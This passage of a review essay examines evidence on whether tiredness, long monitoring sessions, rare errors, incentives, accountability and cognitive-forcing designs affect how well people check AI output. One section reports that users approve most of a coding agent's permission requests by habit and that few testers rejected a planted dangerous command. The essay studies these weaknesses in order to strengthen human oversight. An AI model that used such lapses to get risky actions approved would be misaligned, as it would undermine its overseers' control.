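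According to *No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare* (Andersson, Lindberg and colleagues, 2025), the dispute over the parole data has mostly been about the size of the effect. The paper mentions an unpublished replication that found a weaker effect, and later studies of judges with mixed results. The parole data are consistent with some fatigue, but they don't show that hungry or tired judges deny parole to nearly everyone.

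### Why time of day is not enough

Studies of doctors have found similar patterns. *Decision fatigue among military primary care physicians* describes one study in which doctors prescribed more antibiotics as their shifts went on, and another in which they prescribed more opioids for back pain by the end of the day. Other researchers found that surgeons recommended fewer operations later in their shifts. Each result is easy to attribute to fatigue in hindsight, because a prescription ends the appointment quickly and declining to operate is cautious. But the theory fits almost any result if more treatment and less treatment both count as the easy option.

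*An integrative review on unveiling the causes and effects of decision fatigue* includes a study with a clearer standard, since forecasts turn out to be right or wrong. Across 605,835 earnings forecasts, financial analysts were less accurate when they had already issued many that day. But analysts may start with the companies they know best, which would make their later forecasts less accurate even without fatigue.

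Time of day is an even poorer guide. By late afternoon, people have worked longer, but they have also been awake longer and are at a different point in their daily body rhythms. They may also be hurrying to get home or handling different cases. To isolate the effect of fatigue, researchers need to compare tired and fresh people who handle similar cases at the same hour.

### Nurses on overlapping shifts

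Andersson and colleagues found such a comparison in a Swedish telephone service where nurses rate how urgently callers need care. A journal accepted their plan before they had access to the data, which covered 231,076 calls and 174 nurses. Between 1 p.m. and 5 p.m., morning and afternoon shifts overlapped, and calls went to whichever nurse was available. Nurses on the morning shift had worked an average of six and a half hours and taken about 26 calls, while those on the afternoon shift had worked little more than half an hour.

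The researchers predicted that tired nurses would rate calls as more urgent, as a precaution, and would more often give their own usual rating for that type of complaint. In 9,648 calls from the overlap, nurses near the end of their shift gave only slightly higher ratings (*d* = 0.05, 95% interval −0.002 to 0.10). They were not reliably more likely to give their usual rating, and neither outcome differed reliably between calls before and after breaks.

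Nurses at the same service gave the highest urgency rating to 14.8% of calls at around 8 a.m. and 19.3% at around 6 p.m. This increase could be misleading as evidence of decision fatigue, because the callers probably differed between those times. Many clinics have closed by the evening, for instance.

Andersson and colleagues report that their data were at least 22 times more likely if fatigue had no effect than if it had the predicted one. This overstates the case against a small effect. In their calculation for urgency, the alternative to no effect included differences of ten points or more on a five-point scale, so almost any realistic result would fit no effect better. The interval is a better guide, and it rules out the *d* of 0.2 that they had considered large enough to matter, but not an effect of 0.05.

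They also didn't measure whether the ratings were right. A tired nurse who overrated some calls and underrated as many others would have the same average as a careful one. The nurses used a computer system that guided them through each caller's symptoms, which may have kept them from taking shortcuts. Nobody asked them how tired they were. Still, if a day's work made experienced people rely heavily on habit, this study should have detected it.

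### Checking AI answers after a day's work

*Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* describes people as least likely to catch an automated aid's errors when the aid is usually reliable, they are doing several tasks at once and they are at the end of their shift. *Toward fairness in artificial intelligence for medical image analysis* also lists fatigue as a reason people monitor automation less. Flight simulation experiments support the claim about doing several tasks at once, but a brief search found no experiment that tired people with mental work and then measured whether they checked an aid or an AI system.

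*Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing* (Smith, Kracinovich and colleagues, 2025) is the closest study, but it is about lack of sleep. In it, 36 military personnel stayed awake for more than 24 hours and searched sonar images for threats on the sea floor. An automatic aid marked likely targets, but it missed some and marked harmless objects too. With the aid, people's accuracy stayed stable as the hours passed, but their confidence became a poorer guide to whether they were right, and they trusted the aid less. Everyone used the aid in the later sessions, so the loss of trust may have come from repeatedly seeing its mistakes rather than from lack of sleep. Trusting the aid less also doesn't mean that they checked it more.

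If long mental work mainly makes effort more burdensome, it should affect optional checks most. Wiehler's participants kept doing the required work but became choosier about extra work. An accountant at the end of a long day might likewise carry out a required check nearly as well as in the morning but not open a source cited by a chatbot. In the earlier example, a check was worth $4 and cost $3 in time and effort. If fatigue raised the cost to $4.50, she would skip the check, even though she could still catch 80% of errors. If an undetected error cost $150 instead of $100, the check would be worth $6 and she would do it.

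Wiehler's design would be a good way to test this. After a day of hard or easy tasks, people would receive a mix of right and wrong AI answers, and the researchers would record which sources they opened. Some checks would be optional and others compulsory. If the hard day reduced only the optional checks, people would have become less willing to check. If they also missed more errors on the compulsory ones, they would probably have become less able to check, although people can do compulsory checks carelessly too. The easy tasks would have to be about as boring as the hard ones, or boredom could hide the difference. The test would also have to be short, because reviewing AI answers for hours may itself be tiring.

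## Long sessions of reviewing AI output

People can become worse at reviewing an AI's work the more of it they do. Suppose a programmer spends an afternoon supervising a coding agent, an AI system that writes and runs code and asks her permission before certain steps. After half an hour her attention may fade, which psychologists call the vigilance decrement. By the eightieth request she may click "approve" without reading, because repetition has weakened her response (habituation). And if only one request in a thousand is dangerous, she may miss it because she so rarely sees one (the low-prevalence effect). A break might restore her attention, but dangerous requests would still be rare.

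### Attention over a long watch

During the Second World War, British airborne radar operators missed more submarines the longer they watched their screens. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to study the problem. *Mackworth's clock is still ticking* (Shalev) describes the test he devised. People watched a pointer move around a blank dial, one step a second, and reported whenever it skipped a step. The pointer skipped 12 times in 20 minutes, or about once every 100 movements.

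*Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter about tank crews, reports that detection fell by about 10% in the first half hour of a two-hour session and more slowly after that. A half-hour break restored it completely. Warning people to expect more signals at certain moments made no difference. Performance improved sharply after a telephone call urging them to try harder, perhaps because the call broke the monotony.

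Psychologists still disagree about what changes during a watch. People may become worse at telling signals from non-signals, or they may want stronger evidence before they report one. The number of false alarms helps distinguish these explanations. A reviewer who has become more reluctant to report problems will flag fewer real bugs and fewer harmless lines of code. One who has become worse at telling bugs from harmless code will miss more bugs without raising fewer false alarms. Klein and Feltmate (2025), in *The vigilance decrement*, add that people may stop looking for a while. This reduces hits and false alarms, so it resembles reluctance. In the terms used earlier, not looking is a failure of engagement, while a reduced ability to tell signals from non-signals is a failure of capacity.

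We can't assume that people reading a chatbot's answers get worse at spotting errors as quickly as Mackworth's observers got worse at spotting signals. His signals disappeared at once, whereas a wrong date stays on the page until the reader moves on. In some experiments, people monitored 6 to 36 sources and performed about as well after several hours as at the beginning, although they missed signals throughout. In other complex tasks, performance declined more steeply.

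### Rare errors

Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues found that people are much more likely to miss something they rarely see. In an artificial baggage-screening task, they reduced the share of bags that contained a target from 50% to 1%. According to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, the share of targets people missed rose from 7% to 30%. Unlike Mackworth's pointer, the images stayed on the screen until people decided to move on.

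People may miss rare targets because they get used to answering "nothing there" and do so too quickly, but their attention also lapses. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search for targets that appeared on either 10% or 50% of trials. The researchers attribute most of the misses to mind wandering. If they are right, the low-prevalence effect and the vigilance decrement may partly have the same cause.

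The effect is hard to remove. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts by Wolfe's team, including making people respond more slowly and having them search in pairs. Detection increased only when people were given occasional bursts of searches in which targets were common and they received feedback, and this also caused more false alarms.

Even trained radiologists and airport screeners miss more targets when targets are rare, according to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*. In North America, only three or four of every 1,000 women screened for breast cancer have it, as *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* notes.

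These findings come from people searching images without AI, but an AI aid could make targets even rarer among the images it doesn't mark. Suppose 4 of 1,000 scans show cancer and an AI marks 50 scans as suspicious, including 3 of the 4. Cancer then appears in 6% of the marked scans but in only 1 of the other 950. If the low-prevalence effect applies here, radiologists will be especially likely to miss the cancer that the AI missed.

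The table shows an invented example in which an AI becomes more reliable and its error rate falls from 10% to 1%, but the share of errors that reviewers miss rises from 10% to 40%.

| Per 1,000 answers | Less reliable AI | More reliable AI |
|---|---|---|
| Errors | 100 | 10 |
| Errors that reviewers catch | 90 | 6 |
| Errors that reviewers miss | 10 | 4 |

The reviewers now catch a smaller share of the errors, but fewer errors get past them. In this example, the better AI could not leave people worse off per answer, because even with no review only 10 errors would get through, the same number as before. The total could still rise if people used the AI more. With three times as many answers, 12 errors would get through.

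Each check is also worth much less. If an undetected error costs $100, checking one answer was worth 0.10 × 0.90 × $100 = $9 with the old AI and is worth 0.01 × 0.60 × $100 = 60 cents with the new one. A reviewer who starts skipping checks may be tired or bored, but she may also have noticed that she seldom finds an error.

### Approving a coding agent's requests

*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 97% of its requests for permission to take a particular action but reject 39% of the plans it proposes. Anthropic suggests that many users approve individual requests out of habit.

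A high approval rate is not enough to tell whether someone is checking carefully, because most requests are probably safe and should be approved. Suppose 20 of every 1,000 requests are dangerous. A careful user who rejects all 20, along with 10 harmless ones, approves 97%. A user who rejects 30 at random also approves 97%, but on average stops fewer than one of the dangerous requests.

The figure for plans shows that users don't approve everything they see, but it is inconclusive. People can reject a sound plan because they want something different. A plan is also easier to judge than a line of code, and it affects more of the work that follows.

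Researchers can tell reliable AI from inattentive users only if they know which requests are dangerous. Anthropic therefore hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

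The drop from 17% to 5% is what habituation would produce, but more than four-fifths of the testers wrongly approved the command even early on. Some may have brought the habit from earlier work. Others may not have understood the command, or may not have cared what happened in a test environment that held none of their own code.

Fatigue, fading attention or the rarity of dangerous commands could also explain the drop. Anthropic doesn't say whether it randomized when the command appeared. If it didn't, the testers who had clicked through 50 requests may have been less careful from the start. Anthropic also published these results to explain why it was replacing most of the requests with an automated check, so it had an interest in showing that human review works badly.

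A better test would place dangerous commands at random points in ordinary work and compare how often the same people reject dangerous and harmless ones. Researchers could also record whether people opened the affected files before answering. To find out why performance drops, they could give one group a break, change how the requests look for another, and make dangerous commands more common for a third. If the changed look helped people who had not rested, habituation would be the most likely explanation. Improvement after a break would suggest fatigue or fading attention.

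### Do long experiments create overreliance?

Researchers who study reliance on AI often give people dozens of similar decisions in a row. Zhang, Tong and colleagues, in *Is Overreliance on AI Provoked by Study Design?*, list experiments with 20 to 50 tasks and ask whether people follow bad advice in them partly out of tedium.

In one study, 47 participants read 50 short biographies and chose each person's occupation from five options. A computer model's prediction appeared above each biography, and one prediction in every block of five was wrong. Some participants did all 50 in one session, while others did them in ten short sessions at least an hour apart.

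People followed more wrong predictions as the series went on. Among those who worked in a single session without explanations of the predictions, the share of wrong predictions followed rose from about 47% in the first block to 60% in the last, according to the researchers' fitted lines. The time spent on each biography fell from about 24 seconds to 10.

But people also followed more of the right predictions. In the fitted lines, that share rises from roughly 78% to 87%, so the gap between how often people accepted right and wrong predictions shrank only from about 31 percentage points to 27. Because the model was right four times out of five, the share of sound decisions rose from about 73% to 78%. People seem to have saved effort without doing much worse, although these are rough estimates from a small and noisy experiment.

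Splitting the work into short sessions made no clear difference. Tiredness could still be the cause, because participants complained about having so many sessions, and the short version may have been just as tedious. People may also have come to trust the model more over time, which could happen under any schedule. Zhang and colleagues do not settle on a cause.

Long experiments may therefore exaggerate how readily someone follows an AI they consult once or twice a day, but they may be more realistic than short ones for someone who reviews AI output all afternoon. Session length can't explain overreliance in general, because Shaw and Nave's participants followed about 80% of a chatbot's wrong answers in an experiment with only seven problems. Even in the biographies experiment, people accepted nearly half of the wrong predictions at the start. Researchers could learn more by reporting results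 separately for early and late trials, as Zhang and colleagues did.

### "AI brain fry"

Some workers say that supervising AI tires them. In March 2026 the consulting firm BCG publicized a survey of 1,488 American workers in *When Using AI Leads to "Brain Fry"* (2026), a *Harvard Business Review* article by BCG researchers and colleagues. Of those who used AI, 14% said they had experienced mental fatigue from using or overseeing AI tools beyond their "cognitive capacity", according to Axios' *AI overuse could spark "brain fry," new research finds* (2026). Some described a buzzing feeling, headaches or difficulty focusing.

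People whose work required a lot of AI oversight reported 14% more mental effort, 12% more mental fatigue and 19% more information overload, according to *'AI brain fry' is real* (Rogelberg, 2026). Workers with "brain fry" reported 39% more major errors, according to *Study warns of "AI Brain Fry" as workers hit cognitive limits* (The Decoder).

BCG suggests that AI use "may be causing" the exhaustion, but a survey can't show that it is. People with the heaviest workloads may adopt the most AI tools, and they might be just as tired without them. Changing jobs or managers could also affect both how much AI people use and how they feel. The wording of the question makes the problem worse, because nobody could say yes without also blaming AI for the fatigue.

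The survey provides even less evidence about checking. Workers reported their own errors, and tired people may remember more mistakes or judge themselves more harshly. People who check carefully will also discover more errors. Researchers could test whether oversight is tiring by randomly assigning similar workers to spend a day either reviewing AI output or doing the same job without AI, then giving everyone the same answers to check.

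The Decoder points out that BCG also advises companies on adopting AI. In the survey, workers who used AI to replace repetitive tasks reported 15% lower burnout, although that comparison has the same weakness.

*Defining AI Fatigue in Academic Contexts* (Miranda, Parreño and Rivera, 2026) collected more detailed accounts from 1,054 students at three universities in the Philippines. Some were interviewed for 15 to 20 minutes, and others answered the same questions online. The researchers sorted the answers into five kinds of strain, including mental overload, loss of motivation and guilt about authorship. They linked 72 responses to exhaustion from checking many outputs and 41 to rereading because the AI gave different answers.

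These accounts describe what checking can feel like, but they don't show how common the problem is, because the researchers asked leading questions, such as how frequent AI use had "negatively affected" students' learning habits, motivation or focus. Miranda and colleagues also propose that the strain builds up in stages, but they did not follow students over time to see whether it does.

### Giving up after using AI

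Using AI may also make people less persistent afterwards. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments that tested this with 1,222 Americans. The researchers randomly assigned some people to solve problems with a chatbot and others to work alone. The chatbot, GPT-5, already had the solutions, so typing "answer?" was enough to get one. After at most 10 or 15 minutes, the researchers removed the chatbot without warning and gave everyone the same three problems to solve alone. People could skip a problem, and mistakes did not reduce their pay.

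| Experiment | Solved after AI | Solved without earlier AI | Skipped after AI | Skipped without earlier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first study | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second study | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

People who had used AI solved fewer problems in all three experiments. They also skipped more, but in the second experiment that difference was small enough to be chance.

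The first experiment probably overstates the effects. The researchers excluded people who solved fewer than 3 of the first 12 problems, but someone with the chatbot could pass without knowing how to do fractions. This removed 43 of the 163 people working alone but only 6 of the 191 with AI, which probably left more weak students in the AI group. The second experiment avoided this problem by instead using a test that everyone took before the chatbot appeared, and both effects were smaller.

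Mental fatigue is an unlikely explanation, since the people with AI had presumably done less work. Liu and colleagues suggest that fast answers make unaided work seem slower and more effortful by comparison. Another possibility is that people who worked alone got more practice. Those who had let the chatbot do the fractions may have skipped the last problems because they expected to get them wrong, in which case they were less able to solve the problems as well as less willing to try.

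In the second experiment, 61% of the people with AI said they had used it mainly to get answers. They skipped 13% of the final problems, while those who had asked for hints or clarification skipped 5%. But people chose how to use the chatbot, so the two groups may have differed in other ways, even though they had done about equally well on the earlier test.

The researchers tested people immediately, so nobody knows how long the effect lasts. They also did not ask anyone to check an AI's answer. People who become less willing to work through problems after using AI may also be less willing to work through one to test an answer. However, someone checking starts with the AI's answer, and finding a mistake in a worked solution can take less effort than solving the problem from scratch.

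## Incentives, delays and other ways to prompt deliberation

People who have to check an AI's answers while tired or stressed can't always stop and rest. An employer or software designer might still get them to think harder, for instance by paying for accuracy, asking them to justify their decisions, or holding back the AI's answer until they have tried the problem themselves. Researchers have tested all three methods, but mostly without first making participants tired or stressed.

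### A month's income for a right answer

If people make reasoning errors because they don't try hard enough, a large enough bonus should prevent most of the errors. *Cognitive Biases* (Enke, Gneezy and colleagues, 2023) tested this with 1,236 students in Nairobi. Each student answered two questions without a bonus, then two questions of a different kind for a possible bonus of either $1.30 or $130, which was more than the typical student's monthly income.

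Some of the questions came from the CRT. Another asked how likely a woman with a positive mammogram is to have breast cancer, if 1% of women her age have it, the test detects 80% of cancers, and 9.6% of women without cancer also test positive. Of 1,000 women her age, 10 have cancer, and 8 of them test positive. About 95 of the other 990 also test positive, so the chance is 8 ÷ 103, or just under 8%, though most people guess far higher.

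A third puzzle showed four cards marked 3, 8, green and brown. A friend says that every card with an even number on one side is green on the other. To test him, you have to turn over the 8 and the brown card. Many people turn over the green card, which can't prove him wrong whatever is on the back. The researchers also used easier versions of the last two puzzles, one with counts instead of percentages and one about checking drinkers' ages in a bar.

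| Task | Right, $1.30 | Right, $130 | Seconds, $1.30 | Seconds, $130 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRT | 38% | 48% | 157 | 213 |
| Mammogram type, percentages | 11% | 8% | 303 | 445 |
| Mammogram type, counts | 25% | 33% | 369 | 560 |
| Cards, numbers and colors | 19% | 14% | 175 | 227 |
| Cards, drinking age | 59% | 62% | 106 | 135 |

Only the improvement on the CRT was statistically significant. The large bonus also made no difference in another task, where an irrelevant number pulled people's estimates toward it. Sixty-eight researchers and students had predicted that accuracy would rise by about a quarter with each increase in pay.

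The large bonus increased engagement, with people spending about 40% longer on the questions, but their answers improved little. Enke and colleagues suggest that most of these problems require the right approach, which people don't easily find by trying harder. The tempting answers on the CRT are easier to disprove, so extra effort helps more there. A patient who is very worried about a chatbot's explanation of her mammogram might likewise read it five times and still not notice that it leaves out how rare the cancer is.

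The experiment says less about tired people, who may know the right method but not feel like using it.

### Payment and feedback with a chatbot

A much smaller payment came with much larger gains in the third experiment in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, but that experiment combined payment with feedback. Shaw and Nave had 450 people attempt CRT problems online with a chatbot that was sometimes wrong, plus one problem without the chatbot. They randomly assigned 238 people to earn 20 cents and a ticket in a $20 lottery for each right answer, and told them after every problem whether they had got it right. The other 212 received neither bonuses nor feedback.

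| Measure | Neither | Payment and feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers without the chatbot | 42.4% | 64.2% |
| Followed the chatbot when it was right | 87.6% | 92.2% |
| Rejected the chatbot's answer when it was wrong | 20.0% | 42.3% |
| Right answers, chatbot right | 68.5% | 81.0% |
| Right answers, chatbot wrong | 30.7% | 45.5% |

With payment and feedback, people followed fewer of the chatbot's wrong answers and slightly more of its right ones, so they had not simply come to distrust it. The gap between the shares of right and wrong answers they followed rose from 7.6 to 34.5 percentage points, but they still followed more than half of the wrong answers.

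Some of the improvement had little to do with checking the chatbot's answers. Payment and feedback raised accuracy by about 22 points on the problem without the chatbot, compared with 15 points on the problems where the chatbot was wrong. People had become better at the puzzles, either because they tried harder or because they had learned that the obvious answer was usually wrong. The chatbot still influenced them about as much. With payment and feedback, their accuracy was 36 points higher when the chatbot was right than when it was wrong, compared with 38 points higher without them.

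Everyone who was paid also got feedback, so the experiment can't show which mattered. Payment raises L, the loss from an undetected error. Feedback shows people that the chatbot makes mistakes, which raises their estimate of p, and it may also teach them to spot the trick, which raises q. Enke's results suggest that feedback accounted for most of the effect. In Nairobi, students did about as well on the CRT for $1.30 as for nothing, and $130 added only 10 points. This comparison is loose because the unpaid questions always came first and the two experiments used different people and procedures. A better test would add a group with payment only and a group with feedback only.

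If the benefit comes from feedback, it will be hard to reproduce at work, where nobody knows straight away which of the AI's answers were wrong. An employer could plant some known errors and tell reviewers afterwards which ones they had missed. Wolfe's team used a similar method to get people to find rare targets more often, but it also led to more false alarms.

### Having to explain yourself

Employers can also give people a personal stake in avoiding mistakes by making them answer for their decisions. *Accounting for the effects of accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999) reviews the research on when this reduces bias, has no effect or makes bias worse. The psychologist Philip Tetlock later told Government Executive (2017) that most forms of accountability don't improve judgment. People benefit only if they expect to answer to an audience they respect and whose views they don't know,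 and if they are under no pressure to justify anything they have already said or done.

According to the theory tested in *Social and cognitive strategies for coping with accountability* (1989), people who know what their audience thinks move toward that view, and people who have already committed themselves defend their position. People who don't know the audience's view and haven't committed themselves can't use either of these easier strategies. They have to anticipate objections, so they criticize their own reasoning.

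Suppose an analyst approves a chatbot's market report on Monday, and on Tuesday her manager asks her why. She will probably look for reasons the report was fine. If she knows that the manager loves chatbots, she has even less reason to look for faults. It would be better to tell her, before she opens the report, that she will have to explain how she checked it to a respected colleague whose opinion of the report she can't guess.

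In laboratory experiments, people who expect to explain how they reached a decision generally search for information more thoroughly and judge probabilities better than people held responsible for how it turns out (Patil, Vieider and Tetlock, 2014, *Process Versus Outcome Accountability*). But most people asked about their method didn't know which methods the questioner favored, so they had to work out what they could defend. Workers who follow a company's fixed checking procedure already know what to defend, and they may tick every box without reading the AI's answer. Patil and colleagues also point out that experimenters often promised a respectful interview to people who had to explain their method, and only a score or a bonus to those judged on results, which may explain part of the difference.

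Accountability could backfire on people who are already stressed, since an audience can itself cause stress, as it does in the Trier test. One explanation for the poorer results of outcome accountability is that it raises stress past the point where people think flexibly. Tetlock and Mellers (2011), in *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, call accountability "no panacea" for intelligence agencies, although many people demanded more of it after the September 11 attacks.

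### Faint print, waiting and training

For several years psychologists thought that hard-to-read text could make people deliberate. Alter, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2007), in *Overcoming Intuition*, gave 40 Princeton students the CRT in either a clear font or a small, pale gray italic one. Students averaged 1.90 out of 3 with the clear font and 2.45 with the faint one. The result fits Thompson's idea that answers feel right when they come easily, since the effort of reading might make people less sure of their first answer.

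*Disfluent Fonts Don't Help People Solve Math Problems* (Meyer, Frederick and colleagues, 2015) pooled the original experiment on hard-to-read fonts with 16 attempts to repeat it, for a total of more than 7,000 people. The font had no effect on the share of problems people solved. It slowed them down slightly, presumably because faint print takes longer to read.

Making people wait doesn't help much either. In the experiment by Bilancini and colleagues, a one-minute delay raised CRT scores by a small and uncertain amount. *Activating reflective thinking with decision justification and debiasing training* (Isler, Yilmaz and Doğruyol, 2020) compared several techniques in a preregistered online experiment with 1,748 people. Neither a delay nor writing about a time when careful reasoning had led to a good result clearly improved scores on a version of the CRT. Asking people to justify their answers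 did, and so did a short training in which people tried a few questions that invite common errors and then learned the right answers. *How to activate intuitive and reflective thinking in behavior research?* (Isler and Yilmaz, 2023) tested a wider range of techniques on 1,667 people, and a longer training raised scores the most.

The training resembles the feedback in Shaw and Nave's experiment, which is another reason to suspect that feedback mattered more than the 20 cents. But people who have just fallen for several trick questions will be on guard for the next one. A wrong date in a chatbot's summary doesn't look like a trick question, so the training may not help people notice it.

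### Cognitive forcing

Software designers can make people think before they accept an AI's answer, an approach called cognitive forcing. It comes from medicine, where a doctor might have to name an alternative diagnosis before settling on one. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) applied it to AI advice in *To Trust or to Think*. In their experiment, 199 people looked at photographs of meals and chose which ingredients to replace to reduce the carbohydrates. Some had to answer before they saw the AI's suggestion, some had to wait 30 seconds for it, and some saw it only if they asked.

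People using these designs followed fewer wrong suggestions than people who saw the AI's answer and an explanation straight away, but they tended to like the most effective designs least. The designs also worked better for people who enjoy thinking, so they may help less when people are too tired to want to think.

Later experiments had less clear results. *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* (2026) reports three in which people judged whether two photos showed the same man, with help from a program that was right 92.5% of the time. In the first, 80 people always saw the program's verdict for half of the pairs and had to press a key to see it for the other half. They pressed the key about a quarter of the time. When they had to ask for the verdict, they did slightly worse on pairs the program got right and somewhat better on pairs it got wrong, though the second difference could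 be due to chance. Overall accuracy was about the same either way.

In the second experiment, 77 people always saw the program's verdict but sometimes had to ask for a score showing how similar the faces were. When they asked for the score, they agreed with the program less often and did worse on pairs it had judged correctly. The researchers suspect that people request a verdict when they can't decide and a score when they already distrust the verdict. If so, people may ask for extra evidence mainly to confirm their doubts, even when the verdict is right.

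The third experiment compared showing the verdict from the start with showing it only if it contradicted the person's first answer. The figures below restate its results per 1,000 decisions, of which the program got 75 wrong.

| Final decisions | Verdict always shown | Verdict shown only after disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong, though the program was right | 56 | 40 |
| Wrong, matching the program's error | 21 | 28 |
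| Right | 923 | 932 |

The paper concludes overall that withholding advice may reduce reliance on wrong advice but also makes people neglect right advice. This experiment found nearly the opposite, as people made better use of the program when it was right but ended up sharing more of its errors. In 19 of the 28 cases, they had made the same mistake before seeing any advice, so no disagreement prompted them to look again. In the other nine, they switched from a right answer to the program's wrong one. The difference in total accuracy could easily be due to chance.

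Forcing people to think about an AI's plan has also had uncertain results. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) had 214 people review AI-written plans and drafts for five writing tasks, such as summarizing a news article. Three of the five contained a planted flaw, such as a missing step. After seeing the draft, one group had to identify an assumption behind one of the plan's steps, another had to say what would happen if the most important step failed, a third did both exercises, and a fourth did neither.

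People who looked for assumptions accepted the fewest flawed drafts, and people who imagined a failure accepted the most. That difference was statistically reliable, but neither group differed reliably from people who did no exercise. Ghosh and colleagues nevertheless conclude that looking for assumptions reduces overreliance. Their regression analysis seems to contradict this, because the odds of giving accurate feedback were less than half as high for people who looked for assumptions as for people who did no exercise. In the regression, people also did better on flawed drafts than on sound ones, but in the raw figures they did worse. The researchers may therefore have coded accuracy backward, in which case the regression would support their conclusion. Participants thought imagining a failure was the more helpful exercise, so their opinions are a poor guide to what works.

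### Making checks easier

All of these methods require people to do more work. An alternative is to reduce c, the effort a check takes. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (Welzel and Vincent, 2026) describes experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues in which explanations reduced overreliance only when they made it easier or more worthwhile to check the AI's answer than to trust it. It also describes a study by Kim and colleagues in which explanations made people trust right and wrong answers alike, but clickable sources made them less likely to accept wrong ones.

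Easier checks seem especially promising for people who are mentally fatigued, whose main problem appears to be that effort feels more burdensome. In the earlier example, fatigue raised the accountant's cost of checking from $4 to $4.50, so she skipped the check. If a link takes her straight to the relevant sentence of the source and halves the cost to $2.25, she will resume checking. The link will help less if she is too sleepy to understand the sentence.

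### Do the remedies work on impaired people?

To find out, researchers have to test a remedy on both impaired and unimpaired people. They could assign half of the participants to stay awake all night, give half of each group the remedy, and compare how much it helps the sleep-deprived and the rested.

The experiment by Swaroop and colleagues comes closest to such a test, because it combined cognitive forcing with a deadline. Having people answer before they saw the AI's recommendation cut their rate of following bad recommendations by 5 percentage points without a timer and by 15 with one. This is encouraging, but answering first also took people longer when they were hurried, and a real deadline might not leave them the extra time.

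The experiments that combined stress with money gave conflicting results. In McGuire and Bernkopf's small analysis of men, knowing about the payment seemed to cancel the effect of stress, but in the cold-water experiment, stress weakened the effect of rewards. Shaw and Nave tested a deadline in a different experiment from payment with feedback, so they couldn't tell whether payment and feedback still help when people are in a hurry.

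No published experiment seems to have tested whether any of these remedies helps sleep-deprived or mentally fatigued people check an AI's answers. Remedies that work on rested people may work less well on them. For example, feedback had good results in Shaw and Nave's experiment, but sleep-deprived people in other studies made less use of bad outcomes and were slow to notice that a rule had changed, so they might need many more corrections to learn the same lesson. A fatigued person who has to answer before seeing the AI's suggestion may type a guess without deliberating.

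Such tests are rare partly because they need so many people. Suppose a remedy raises the share of errors caught by 20 percentage points among rested people and by 10 among tired ones. If 100 people are enough to detect the first effect, detecting the difference between the two effects with the same reliability takes about 1,600, half of whom would have to stay up all night. The number needed quadruples because the difference is half as large as the first effect, and it quadruples again because the test compares two effects instead of two averages.
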